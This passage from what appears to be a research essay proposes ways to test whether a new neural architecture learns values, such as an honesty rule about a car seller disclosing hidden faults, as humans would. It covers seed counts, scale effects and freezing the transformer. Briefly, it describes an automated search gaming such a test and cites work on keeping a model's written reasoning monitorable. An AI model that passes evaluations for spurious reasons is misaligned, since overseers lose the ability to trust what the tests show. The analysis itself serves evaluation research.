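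One way to teach a model about values might be to ask people which is the odd one out among a lie, a bluff at poker and an honest mistake, and then train the model on their answers. This could give the model a more human-like concept of lying, but the model would still need to learn to act on it. The training also corrects a finished model without changing the biases of its architecture and optimizer, so a new design would need the same correction.

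### Comparing an old design with a new one

Before adopting a design, developers could train it and its predecessor on the same ambiguous data and compare their choices on held-out cases. McCoy, Frank and Linzen did this with recurrent networks, training them on questions that fit two grammatical rules. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues propose a framework for controlled tests of biases in language.

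For a rule about honesty, the training cases could describe a man who sells used cars and always tells buyers about faults. Every fault in these cases is one that the buyer would discover within a week. He may be following the rule "tell buyers about faults" or the rule "tell buyers about faults they would find anyway". The test would run as follows:

1. Show people the training cases, ask them what the seller would do about a fault that no buyer would ever notice, and keep the questions on which at least 90% agree.
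2. Pretrain both designs on the same text and fine-tune them on the training cases to the same loss, with many random seeds.
3. Ask the models the questions about hidden faults, and count the runs of each design that follow the rule people chose.
4. Fine-tune further copies on cases that do include hidden faults, with the seller disclosing them in one set and concealing them in another.

The last step checks that both designs can learn either rule. If the new design can't learn to disclose hidden faults even from direct examples, its poor result in the main test shows a lack of ability and is only weak evidence about its preference.

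The number of seeds matters because separate runs of one design can learn different rules. If 80% of the old design's runs produce models that choose disclosure, researchers would need about 36 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% (with the usual 5% threshold for significance), and about 290 of each to detect a fall to 70%. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times would save money but miss any differences that arise by chance in pretraining.

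Even so, such a test is practical only on small models, which may not predict how large ones behave. On one mixture of training text, the effect of brackets on the grammar score was +0.3 points at 500 million weights, +1.6 at one billion and −0.3 at three billion. These differences were mostly within the range of the score's fluctuations during training, so a test at one size could easily have been misleading. Developers would need to test several sizes and, ideally, find a trend that holds across them.

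People also disagree about values much more than about grammar. Perhaps 95% would expect the seller to mention failing brakes that no one could detect, but only half would expect him to mention an invisible scratch. If researchers keep only the cases that most people agree on, they won't learn how a design handles the others. The pretraining text may also contain the answers to those cases so often that every design passes. Invented rules would avoid this, but they would make the test less like a test of values.

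The test would become even less reliable if an automated search used it as part of its fitness function. Suppose a design's test score is the sum of its real human-likeness and a quirk that matters only in this test, and that both vary equally between designs. The best score among 1,000 designs would exceed the average by about 4.6 times the standard deviation of either part, and on average half of that difference would come from the quirk. A capable search could make the test less reliable still by finding designs that pass for reasons unrelated to the bias, much as the LSTM got a perfect score on short strings without learning to count. Developers could reduce the problem by hiding the test from the search, applying it only to a few finalists and writing new cases each time. They would also have to avoid sending failed designs back to the search until one passed.

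### Keeping the architecture fixed

Developers could avoid most of this work by keeping the transformer. They might give up little by doing so at present, judging by ASI-ARCH's small gains, but they would give up more as better alternatives appeared. If a new design needs 20% less computation for the same result, a developer who keeps the old one must use 25% more than a rival who switches. If the new design needs only a tenth of the computation, the developer must use ten times as much as the rival, and few companies would do that for long unless their competitors had also agreed to keep the old design.

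A fixed architecture also determines only part of the bias. Developers would still change the optimizer, the batch size, the objective and the share of training that uses rewards, and Hu and colleagues changed how a transformer learned by training it briefly on sequences of brackets. Holding all of these constant would stop most progress and preserve today's bad biases along with the good ones. Fixing the architecture makes more sense as a temporary measure, to give researchers time to compare a new design with the old one. They would learn more if developers changed one component at a time.

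No laboratory or institute appears to have proposed, in 2025 or 2026, that a change of architecture or optimizer should by itself require new safety tests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues come closest, recommending that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning, which would apply to a switch to latent recurrence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a related concern about systems that keep learning after they are evaluated. Neither the recommendation nor the concern would apply to a developer who only replaced Adam with Muon.
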